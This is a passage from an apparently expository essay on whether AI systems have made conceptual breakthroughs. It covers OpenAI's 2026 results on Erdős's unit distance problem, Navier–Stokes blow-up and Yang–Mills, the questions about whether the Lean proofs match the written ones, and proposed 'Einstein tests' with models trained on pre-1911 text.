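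Neither doubt applies to the unit distance problem. Alon thinks every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it, and Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. On 16 April 2026, about a month before the model's proof appeared, Bloom put it on a list of his ten favourite Erdős problems, partly to show sceptics that not all Erdős problems were trivial.

### What Sawin and others did with it

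The model's proof showed that some positive δ exists but did not give its value. Sawin calculated a respectable one within days.

| Result | Exponent of *n* |
|---|---|
| Erdős's grid (1946) | Falls towards 1 as *n* grows |
| The simplified proof in *Remarks* | 1 + 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup> |
| Sawin's improvement | 1.014 |
| Ceiling for Sawin's form of the argument | 1.243 |
| Upper limit for any arrangement (1984) | 1.333 |

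The exponent in *Remarks* is tiny because *A* is vastly larger than *B*. Sawin increased it partly by letting primes split incompletely as the tower grows. This let him use primes as small as 2 and 3, whereas the smallest primes that split completely tend to be large. He also used a tighter upper bound on the number of ideal classes. With his exponent, doubling the number of points raises the number of pairs per point by about 1%. But the new arrangement overtakes the square grid only at around 10<sup>2,000,000</sup> points, according to ScienceAlert.

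Other people have also built on the result. The second conjecture was settled within a week, and *Congruent copies of finite patterns in planar point sets* (2026) cites both OpenAI's proof and Sawin's paper in its work on a related problem. Sawin tried to extend the method to the number of *different* distances among *n* points and to the unit distance problem in three dimensions, but found serious obstacles to both. In the original unit distance problem, each split prime at least doubles the number of choices. In the question about different distances, it improves the count by only a small factor, which is too little to offset the growth of the discriminant.

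### Recombination or a new concept?

By the working test, the disproof was recombination of a very high order, because it used ideas that a number theorist would recognise and introduced no new concept. The model combined those ideas in a way that experts had either not considered or been afraid to try. The result gave mathematicians a new method for constructing point sets and a reason to look for uses of number theory in other geometric problems.

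Bloom takes a similar view, answering "a moderated yes" to his own question of whether we understand discrete geometry better now. He finds that number theory is more relevant to such questions than people suspected, but that the disproof supplied no powerful geometric tool or unexpected structural result, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. Kevin Buzzard, quoted in Philenews' *Η AI νίκησε τον Erdős*, says that the main ideas were in the literature but that combining them took real ingenuity. Shankar is more generous and credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". These judgements are compatible, because an idea can be original without introducing a concept new to the field.

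Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, at first misheard the news and thought the model had *proved* the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved the next morning to learn that it was a disproof. A proof would have seemed to him to need a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he stresses that he isn't claiming this happened. If a human had written the paper, he would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals.

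Gowers then suggests a rough measure of how difficult an idea is to reach. If an expert needs *k* bits of hints and then time *t* to reconstruct a proof, the difficulty is 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t*, since without the hints the expert would have to try all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possibilities. For the unit distance problem, he thinks a few short hints would help an expert a lot: look for a counterexample, generalise the standard construction, and try fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 solution to the related distinct distances problem would need a much longer list of hints, because it relied on several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem.

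As he says, this is speculation, and a hint can seem smaller once you know the answer, but there is some evidence for it. Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture when he gave it a small hint. Wood similarly believes that if someone had assembled the right experts a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. But nobody had any particular reason to assemble them. Part of what had been missing was therefore the decision to look for a counterexample, and a company can make that decision for many problems at once.

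Daniel Litt, who helped check the proof, calls it the first autonomous AI result that he finds exciting in itself. He thinks it is unusual for a short, clever argument to solve a well-known problem without new theory, though he suspects we are about to learn of many more cases. At the time of writing, he thought AI had had little effect on his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, where many people work on long programmes rather than single problems.

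Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, makes the same distinction in *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, an interview with the university's news site, Cursor. He says AI systems are very good at solving problems by applying ideas from one area of mathematics to another, but have much more difficulty developing new theories. The unit distance result supports the first claim. It is weak evidence for the second, because OpenAI asked the model to settle a question and the grader wasn't looking for a theory. Gowers guesses in a footnote that AI will soon also reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

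## Has AI produced new concepts by working deep inside one field?

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This result is a better test of whether AI can reach a new concept by working on one field's current obstacles than the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, which brought number theory into geometry. The Navier–Stokes agents worked almost entirely within the mathematics of fluids, where a few specialists had spent years on one approach and knew what was blocking it.

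### What the problem asks

The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each place and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction), and f is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. The difficult term is (u · ∇)u, because it multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change across space. A flow can therefore stretch and speed itself up while viscosity smooths it out, and mathematicians wanted to know whether viscosity is always enough to keep the flow smooth.

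A finite-time singularity, or blow-up, occurs if a flow that starts out smooth reaches infinite speed somewhere in a finite time. Real fluids are made of molecules and can't do this, so Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that a singularity has no immediate practical consequences. It would mean that the equations stop describing the fluid, which is surprising because they are based on such a simple law.

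Under the official description of the prize problem, written by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, a proof of any one of four statements counts as a solution. In statements A and B, a flow that starts smoothly and has no outside force acting on it stays smooth forever, either in unlimited space or in space that repeats like wallpaper. In C and D, a flow can break down in those settings. C and D allow an outside force, which is an ordinary part of the equations, but the force must be smooth, meaning that neither it nor any of its rates of change ever jumps.

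Without that condition the problem would be trivial. Anyone can write down an incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite at a chosen time, substitute it into the equations, and call whatever is left over f, but that f would normally become infinite too. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the challenge is to find a flow in which the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is well behaved.

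Many experts had in mind the question of whether a blow-up can happen without the force. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that they usually leave the force out, assuming it makes no difference. The new proof depends on the force, and it isn't clear that the method could work without one, so some mathematicians may see the force as a loophole. OpenAI's agents proved C and D, which settles the prize question as written, but A and B could still be true.

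### The strategy people had already built

After 2013, most researchers in this area used computers to look for singularities. They simulated a flow that seemed to blow up, then tried to prove that the errors in the simulation were too small to matter. Luis Martínez-Zoroa broke with this approach in his 2021 doctoral dissertation and developed pencil-and-paper methods with his adviser, Diego Córdoba.

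Laín-Sanclemente (2026), who has worked on the method with both of them, explains it in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades*. The method represents the flow as an infinite sum of layers, each much finer and shorter-lived than the one before. The force introduces a small layer, which grows as the previous, larger layer stretches it. The force then introduces a still finer layer, and the process repeats infinitely many times before the blow-up. If the layers shrink fast enough, each has a negligible effect on itself, and the larger ones are almost constant while it lasts. The original equations then reduce to much simpler ones for each layer's position, shape and strength, while the force absorbs the errors in these approximations.

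This is a good example of people working deep inside one field. Two specialists devised a method for building a singular flow instead of searching for one, and others have since applied the method to several equations. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that the two specialists were the heroes of the story.

The method's weakness was that although each layer needs only a smooth force, infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had constructed a blow-up for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. According to *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), their force had a little less than one and a half derivatives, whereas the prize problem requires infinitely many.

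Laín-Sanclemente describes how to fix this by adding finer sublayers that cancel the roughest part of the force, then more that cancel the roughest part of what remains. If the number of corrections increases without limit as the blow-up approaches, the force becomes smooth.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, obtained a smooth force for the Euler equations in August 2026, after almost a year of work with AI models. They also made the force smooth for a simpler equation that describes fluid in porous ground. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), their paper with a third author on that second result, describes how they divided the work. Claude identified the key elements of the earlier proof and reproduced it, and Claude and Codex wrote most of the text and kept track of the constants. The ideas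 for adapting the proof came from the mathematicians. Claude's original version was overly complicated, and they simplified it with further ideas, some inspired by a technique called convex integration.

### What the agents added

OpenAI started its effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It gave different groups of agents different versions of each open problem, so that some tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth while others looked for a breakdown. Nearly 100 agents first found a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to explore different approaches, and later used Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and write new prompts from them.

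The group that succeeded had received this guidance. It had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version. If all 10,000 agents had run the whole time, together they would have done about a century of work, so this was deep immersion by any ordinary measure. But people chose the problem, decided when to concentrate on it, and arranged for ideas to pass between groups. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included the published work on layers.

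Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI focused on forced blow-ups only after it heard about his and Alpöge's work, and he asked whether its models had trained on the drafts they had put into Codex. OpenAI denies having seen their work, but Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, points out that the company admits it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If that happened, some of what looks like the agents' contribution may have come from Buckmaster and Alpöge.

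| Work | Equations | Outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, by 2023 | Euler | Limited smoothness |
| Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng | Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity | Limited smoothness |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster, August 2026 | Euler | Smooth |
| OpenAI's agents, September 2026 | Euler | None |
| OpenAI's agents, September 2026 | Navier–Stokes | Smooth |

The best guide to the agents' mathematics is *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026), an account by two mathematicians at Fudan University. It describes the basic flow, a vortex that collapses towards a point. Let λ be the square root of the time remaining before the blow-up. The vortex is about λ wide and λ<sup>1−δ</sup> tall, and it spins at a speed of about λ<sup>−1−δ</sup>, where δ is a fixed positive number below 1/200. As λ shrinks to zero, the speed grows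 without bound and the vortex becomes ever taller relative to its width.

The energy stays finite because the vortex loses volume faster than it gains speed. Its energy is roughly its speed squared times its volume:

λ<sup>−2−2δ</sup> × λ² × λ<sup>1−δ</sup> = λ<sup>1−3δ</sup>

This goes to zero as λ does, since 3δ is much less than 1.

This vortex does not satisfy the equations on its own, because some momentum is missing in a ring around its axis. A force that supplied it directly would become infinite at the blow-up. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, Lei and Ren explain how the proof supplies the momentum from within the fluid, using rapid oscillations that they call pulses. A pulse can add almost nothing to the average velocity and still carry momentum towards or away from the axis, because momentum transport depends on products of velocities, which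 need not average to zero. The cosine of an angle, for example, averages to zero over a full turn, but its square averages to one half. The vortex amplifies each pulse and then viscosity damps it, which confines the pulse to a small region and a short time.

Pulses that obey the equations can carry momentum only in certain directions, which form a cone. The proof therefore needs a vortex whose missing momentum always lies inside this cone. Small errors still remain, and the proof removes them through repeated corrections. The force left near the singular point shrinks faster than any power of λ, so it stays smooth through the blow-up.

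Most of these ingredients are not new. Producing an average stress with rapid oscillations is the central idea of convex integration, which Camillo De Lellis and László Székelyhidi developed for the Euler equations and Buckmaster himself later helped apply to Navier–Stokes. Other researchers had studied how a background flow amplifies short waves. According to Lei and Ren, the main difference from convex integration is that here the vortex determines how the oscillations evolve, and the cone describes which ones are possible.

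Experts describe the proof's debt to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa differently. Laín-Sanclemente lists OpenAI among the users of their method, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* says the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to Alpöge and Buckmaster's. Lei and Ren draw more of a contrast, since each layer in the earlier constructions amplifies a finer one, whereas the pulses in OpenAI's sustain a collapsing vortex. All of this suggests the agents extended a human programme and combined it with techniques from neighbouring parts of the same field. The cone is the closest thing to a new concept, but part of its definition matches a known condition for instability in a swirling flow, and it's too early to know whether the cone will be useful for anything else.

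### Does the Lean proof match the paper?

Mathematicians trust the Navier–Stokes result largely because Lean accepted it, but Lean may have accepted a different argument from the one people are reading. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, it usually counts as successful if Lean accepts any proof of the stated theorem, even one that doesn't keep the original reasoning.

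They demonstrated the problem by giving GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of the correct (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Astra returned a valid Lean proof with the right factors. Someone who saw only that the Lean proof passed could have concluded that the original proof was sound.

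Bastounis and colleagues then found two mismatches between the written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean code. One lemma in the paper controls *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. In a later step, which limits an effect of pressure, the Lean code proves a different inequality with a different argument. They do not say whether the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

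These mismatches concern technical estimates rather than the vortex or the pulses, and an extra derivative is probably harmless for functions that have infinitely many. But they mean that a Lean check is poor evidence about which ideas made a proof work. Lei and Ren's account is better evidence, because they had to follow the written argument to rewrite it. They also used a simpler model of the vortex's core and fewer reconstructions of the pressure, which would have been hard without understanding the proof. Their version is itself a recent preprint, and it is more than 280 pages long, compared with 166 for OpenAI's.

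### The October papers

OpenAI gave the same internal model about 4,000 open problems, and on 6 October it released the successes. The newsletter thezvi (2026) describes 722 manuscripts in 372 families, though three manuscripts were later withdrawn, leaving 719. Hindustan Times (2026) counts 127 solved problems with Lean code and only ten for which OpenAI published the model's reasoning.

If each family counts as one solved problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed on. Failures concentrated among problems that experts expect to need new theory would be evidence of a limit, while failures scattered at random would be a reason to doubt one.

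The successes involved much less sustained work in one field than the Navier–Stokes proof did. Most came from a single prompt, and the average solution used about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with one of OpenAI's public models. Such short runs are more likely to find a good way to use known mathematics than to develop new mathematics, although nobody has read enough of the papers to be sure.

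Experts' early reactions have focused much more on what the model proved than on how it did so. For example, mathematicians had known that the zeros of Riemann's function stay away from a certain line, but only by a margin that gets thinner higher up. One October paper claims a margin of fixed width. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University had expected even a slightly thicker margin to be a massive breakthrough. Steven Strogatz had a similar reaction to a claimed advance in matrix multiplication.

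### Yang–Mills, Kakeya and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a rigorous sense. The prize problem also asks for a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles, a property known as the mass gap. An expert has described the source of OpenAI's method.

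Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except that it was very complicated. He believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. On this account, the key idea was old, and the AI extended it by doing difficult work that too few people had been able to do.

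As with Navier–Stokes, a few specialists had already found the approach. Witten knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is far off. If AI solved that part of the problem soon, that would be much better evidence of a conceptual breakthrough than the existence proof is.

On 10 November, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI said it was satisfied with the existence proof. Its members had checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They published the code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they don't claim to understand fully. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the Columbia University physicist and blogger Peter Woit objects that the proof does not settle the existence half of the prize problem. Under the official description, a weak form of existence does not count unless the solver also establishes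 further properties, and he says OpenAI has proved only the weak form. He could be right even if every line of the code is correct.

OpenAI announced two other results on the same day: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment pointing in every direction. Mathematicians had already proved it in up to three dimensions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI released the model's output for both results so that experts could start working out what they mean. The Hindustan Times report, from about the end of October, mentions no independent confirmation of either.

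### What counts as progress?

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which now has the support of 28 medallists and more than 8,000 other researchers. The medallists argue that AI companies that test their models on open problems risk shutting down lines of research before these have produced new techniques, questions or understanding. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Tao made a related point when he called the Millennium problems lighthouses that attract human effort. If a machine solves one of these problems in a way nobody can follow, people may lose their reason to work on it and gain little in return.

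Early reactions to the Navier–Stokes paper supported this worry. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. By contrast, Gamburd reports in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) that once Buckmaster had worked through his and Alpöge's result on the Euler equations, he could explain its main ideas to Tao in half an hour by phone.

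But how clearly a proof is written doesn't determine whether it contains a new idea. Maynard and Gómez-Serrano were describing how hard it was to get ideas out of the paper, and Lei and Ren started to fix that within weeks. Martínez-Zoroa's criticism is more relevant to originality. Mint quotes him describing the paper as "a bit of a Frankenstein of different parts of research", a complaint about recombination as well as clarity.

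People have also begun to build on the result. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) start with any smooth flow, make it vanish in a small region, and insert a shrunken copy of OpenAI's vortex there. The two flows don't interact, so the combined flow blows up but keeps the original flow's initial velocity. They use this to show that, for a fluid that starts at rest, there are forces arbitrarily close to any smooth force that cause a blow-up, provided the measure of closeness gives little enough weight to fine detail.

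This counts in favour of the Navier–Stokes proof under the working test, since nobody could have answered that question before. But Cao and colleagues use the vortex as a finished component, and any other blow-up with the same properties would have worked just as well. Their paper is therefore evidence that the theorem is useful, not that the agents found a powerful new idea. Mint mentions only one or two cases so far in which researchers have built on OpenAI's results. Martin Hairer, who signed the medallists' statement and advises OpenAI, says that a problem's real importance depends on the new lines of research it eventually opens.

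### Solving problems and building theories

Gamburd describes two proposals for recognising when AI has done more than solve problems. One, which Gowers made in August 2026, is to look for theorems that AI proves with methods that are surprising at first but come to seem beautiful and natural. The Navier–Stokes proof could still pass this test, because more people now understand it, although how natural a method seems is partly a matter of taste.

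Peter Sarnak of Princeton proposed a stricter test. He would ask an AI system, given no outside data or theory, whether a conjecture that Srinivasa Ramanujan made in 1916 is true. Pierre Deligne proved it in the 1970s using a large body of theory that Alexander Grothendieck and others had built. Sarnak predicts that the AI would fail because it would have to create the theory first. He is probably right about current systems. But Deligne would have failed too without that body of theory, so failure would not show that AI is worse than people at adding to existing theory.

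Imaginary numbers are a better test case, because the concept came out of an attempt to solve equations. Mint raises the question of whether an AI could have invented them and reports that the answer is unclear. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians had a formula for cubic equations. For *x*³ = 15*x* + 4, it gives

*x* = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

No ordinary number has a square of −121, so the formula appears to have failed. Yet *x* = 4 is a solution, since 64 = 60 + 4. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli showed that the formula works after all if you calculate with √−1 as though it were a number. The cube of 2 + √−1 is 2 + √−121, and the cube of 2 − √−1 is 2 − √−121, so the formula becomes

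*x* = (2 + √−1) + (2 − √−1) = 4

An AI system rewarded for solving this equation would have no reason to do what Bombelli did. It could try whole numbers, find 4 almost immediately, and earn the full reward. A harder problem, such as finding a general formula using roots, might have pushed it further. Mathematicians have since proved that when a cubic with whole-number coefficients has three real solutions, and none of them is a fraction or a whole number, no formula using only real roots can express them. To find a general formula, the system would therefore have had to use square roots of negative numbers.

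Solving hard problems is some evidence of an ability to build theories, because some problems can't be solved in the required way without a new object. The cone that the agents needed for the Navier–Stokes proof is a modest example. But a solver can use such an object only once. Bombelli wrote down rules for calculating with complex numbers, which let other people use them on other problems. A proof checker gives no reward for writing such rules.

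As with the unit distance problem, OpenAI asked only for solutions, so its results can't show whether AI could do the same. Asking a current model to invent imaginary numbers wouldn't help either, because they appear many times in its training data. A fair test needs a model trained on text that doesn't contain the concept, and far too little text survives from before 1545 to train a capable one. Researchers would have to choose a more recent idea, with enough text from before anyone had it.

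## Could a model that knows only the past discover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could reach general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would accept success as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he puts the cutoff at 1910 and says that current systems would clearly fail.

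The cutoff date determines how much of Einstein's work the model would have to reproduce. Einstein published the equivalence principle, his idea about falling bodies, in his 1907 review, and in 1911 he used it to calculate how much the Sun should bend starlight. A complete collection of text up to 1911 would include both papers, so the model would start with the principle and have to turn it into a geometry of spacetime with the right equations. That is still hard, but it is closer to the kind of derivation that even Zahavy thinks a current model could manage. To test whether a model could come up with the 1907 idea, the text would have to stop at the end of 1906.

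In May 2026, five researchers set out a more detailed version, called the Einstein Test, in *Communications of the ACM*. An expert committee picks a past breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it, and the system trains on nothing else. Testers then describe the problems that scientists of the time had not solved. The system can request an experiment, and the testers supply the data if the experiment was possible in that period. If it wasn't, the system can design another, which the testers have to carry out. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or supersedes it.

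The proposal also includes a prospective test, in which a system receives all current knowledge and tries to make a new breakthrough in a chosen field. Ideally, the system would have passed the retrospective test first. The researchers expect success on the retrospective test to be a sign of future success. They acknowledge that the prospective test would take far more time and money.

### Models trained on old text

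Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to running the retrospective test. His project, Machina Mirabilis, uses a language model with 3.29 billion weights, trained on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900. He trained it further on old physics texts and then with reinforcement learning. One version, described in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, received evidence for the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation or radioactive decay and had to work out why nineteenth-century physics could not account for it.

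*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a 2026 *Nature* article in which Philip Ball described the results. Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift and observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers about the photoelectric effect described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which sounds a little like the modern idea of the photon, but the model did not develop the idea. Most of its attempts failed. It usually imitated the language of old physics books without grasping how the phenomena were related.

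In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model trained on English text from before 1931. They chose that date because older works are out of copyright in the United States. The model can't be used to test whether a model would discover relativity, since many books had explained the theory by 1930. They suggest three later targets instead: Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process used in photocopiers.

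Turing's paper would be the best test of these for conceptual breakthroughs. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked in 1928 whether a mechanical procedure could settle every statement of a certain kind of logic, so the question predates the cutoff. But nobody had yet precisely defined a mechanical procedure, and Turing's definition became one of the founding ideas of computer science. The helicopter would mainly test engineering, because inventors had been building similar machines for decades.

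So far, Levine and colleagues have published a more modest test, in which models trained on pre-1931 text try to write Python programs. The models saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. Their only correct answers were one-line programs and small changes to the examples. One model took a real but very small step beyond its training text. After seeing a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

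*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish historical models, gives the sizes of two other projects, Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM. Hla trained a second model, *GPT-1905*, on text from just before special relativity.

| Model | Text ends | Weights | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens |
| GPT-1905 (Hla) | 1905 | 3.29 billion | About 40 billion tokens |
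| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

### Keeping later knowledge out

A single paragraph about curved spacetime in the training data could ruin the test. Collections of old texts often contain later material because libraries record wrong dates and publishers reissue old books with new introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, but an earlier version of talkie still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and the current one contains some about the Second World War and the division of Germany. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* mentions that Hla's standard base model also includes some data from after 1900, which is why he trained a stricter one.

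Later knowledge can also get in through the tools researchers use to prepare the model. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems for transcribing scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts. To teach talkie to follow instructions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate its answers, and after this training an earlier version wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern website. That style is harmless in a chatbot, but a rating model trained on Einstein's work might also reward physics answers that are closer to his ideas, and the model being trained would learn that preference without ever seeing his work.

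Researchers can check whether later text leaked into a model's training data by asking the model about later events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 historical events for this test, and a correct answer about any event after the cutoff suggests a leak. The test is more likely to detect leaked text about wars and presidents than a stray page of physics.

A model may also know little about the years just before its cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) measured how well a model of classical Chinese predicted accounts of each year's events. The predictions worsened gradually, starting before the nominal cutoff of 1840, because the court chronicles that dominate the later part of its training text end in 1820. If a physics collection thinned out in the same way, a model with a 1911 cutoff would know least about the work from 1905 to 1911, which it would need most. Much of that work was also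 in German, whereas talkie and TypewriterLM were trained on English.

### Too little old text

Developers who want text from before 1911 are limited to what has survived. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cutoff would leave less. The text is also of poor quality, because all of it comes from scanned paper. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

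A discovery test requires a model to write out a theory of gravity at length, and historical models are weak at writing their own answers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. The historical models did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to the right answer, but they could not compete with commercial models when they had to write an answer themselves.

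Levine and colleagues have a good way to measure this handicap. They trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on text from the web. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard exams, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Anyone running a relativity test could ask such a twin to explain relativity. If it can't, even after training on hundreds of explanations, then we can't learn anything about invention from its historical counterpart's failure to invent the theory.

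### Prompts that contain the discovery

Hla's lift prompt revealed what Einstein worked out himself in 1907. The *Communications of the ACM* proposal warns against such guidance, but one of its examples has the same flaw. It suggests that a system trying to rediscover special relativity might have to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had measured time dilation in 1905, and physicists went looking for it because the theory predicted it.

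Even an accurate prompt can help a model considerably by selecting the relevant facts. Suppose that, of the many facts physicists knew in 1911, a prompt mentions only that all bodies fall at the same rate and that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The person who wrote the prompt has then done most of the searching. Hassabis himself calls asking the right question the hardest part of science, and a prompt like this removes that part from the test.

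In 1911 astronomers were puzzled by irregularities in the Moon's motion as well as Mercury's. The Moon's turned out to come from the Earth's slightly uneven rotation and needed no new theory of gravity. A fairer prompt would list Mercury's motion among decoys like the Moon's and dozens of other unsolved problems, or list nothing and ask which part of physics most needed rethinking.

### Graders who know the answer

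Hindsight makes vague answers look better than they are. The "independent pulses" in Hla's experiment impress a reader who knows about photons, but the physicist George Stokes had suggested in the 1890s that X-rays were irregular pulses in the ether, the medium then thought to carry light. The model may have been repeating something close to Stokes's idea, which still treated X-rays as waves.

A strict pass mark avoids this problem but can reject good work. If an answer must be equivalent to the historical discovery or better, Einstein's 1913 theory would fail, which already treated gravity as geometry but had the wrong equations. A rival theory that the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published in 1912 and 1913 would also fail. It was consistent with the speed limit set by special relativity, and Einstein took it seriously. It implied that gravity does not bend light, which observers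 could not rule out until 1919. A model that produced Nordström's theory from 1911 physics would have done excellent work by the standards of the time, but a grader with a modern textbook would mark it wrong.

Graders could instead judge the model's theory mixed in with real proposals from those years, without being told which was which, using only the evidence then available. They would still disagree, as experts have about the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, takes a more generous view of the disproof than Bloom does. 张 reports that he calls it a genuine conceptual advance because the model behind it introduced some small new abstractions.

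### One famous success

General relativity is a tempting test case because it was right, but at the time a cautious scientist had good reason to prefer an explanation that kept Newton's theory. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit in the nineteenth century, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and found Neptune in 1846. They proposed another to explain Mercury's orbit, and The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* notes that they even named it Vulcan, but it didn't exist.

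If a test contains only cases like Mercury's orbit, a system can do well by always proposing a new theory. In real research that system would usually be wrong, because most anomalies turn out to be mistakes or to have ordinary explanations. A good test would also include the orbit of Uranus, and the system would have to propose an unseen planet for Uranus and a new theory of gravity for Mercury, without being told which explanation fits which orbit.

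### What passing or failing would mean

A clean pass would be very strong evidence that a system trained on existing text can make a conceptual breakthrough. If the training cutoff fell before 1907, it would also refute Zahavy's argument. The model should have to commit to one theory and defend it, because if it wrote 10,000 theories and a physicist found general relativity among them, the physicist would have exercised the judgement that Einstein needed.

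A failure would be much harder to interpret. The existing historical models are so weak that they would probably fail even if language models in general can make conceptual breakthroughs. A strong model's failure would not show that it fell short of ordinary human ability, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover general relativity. NewsNowGr's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports a similar objection from Elon Musk, who says the test describes superintelligence rather than AGI because Einstein was so exceptional.

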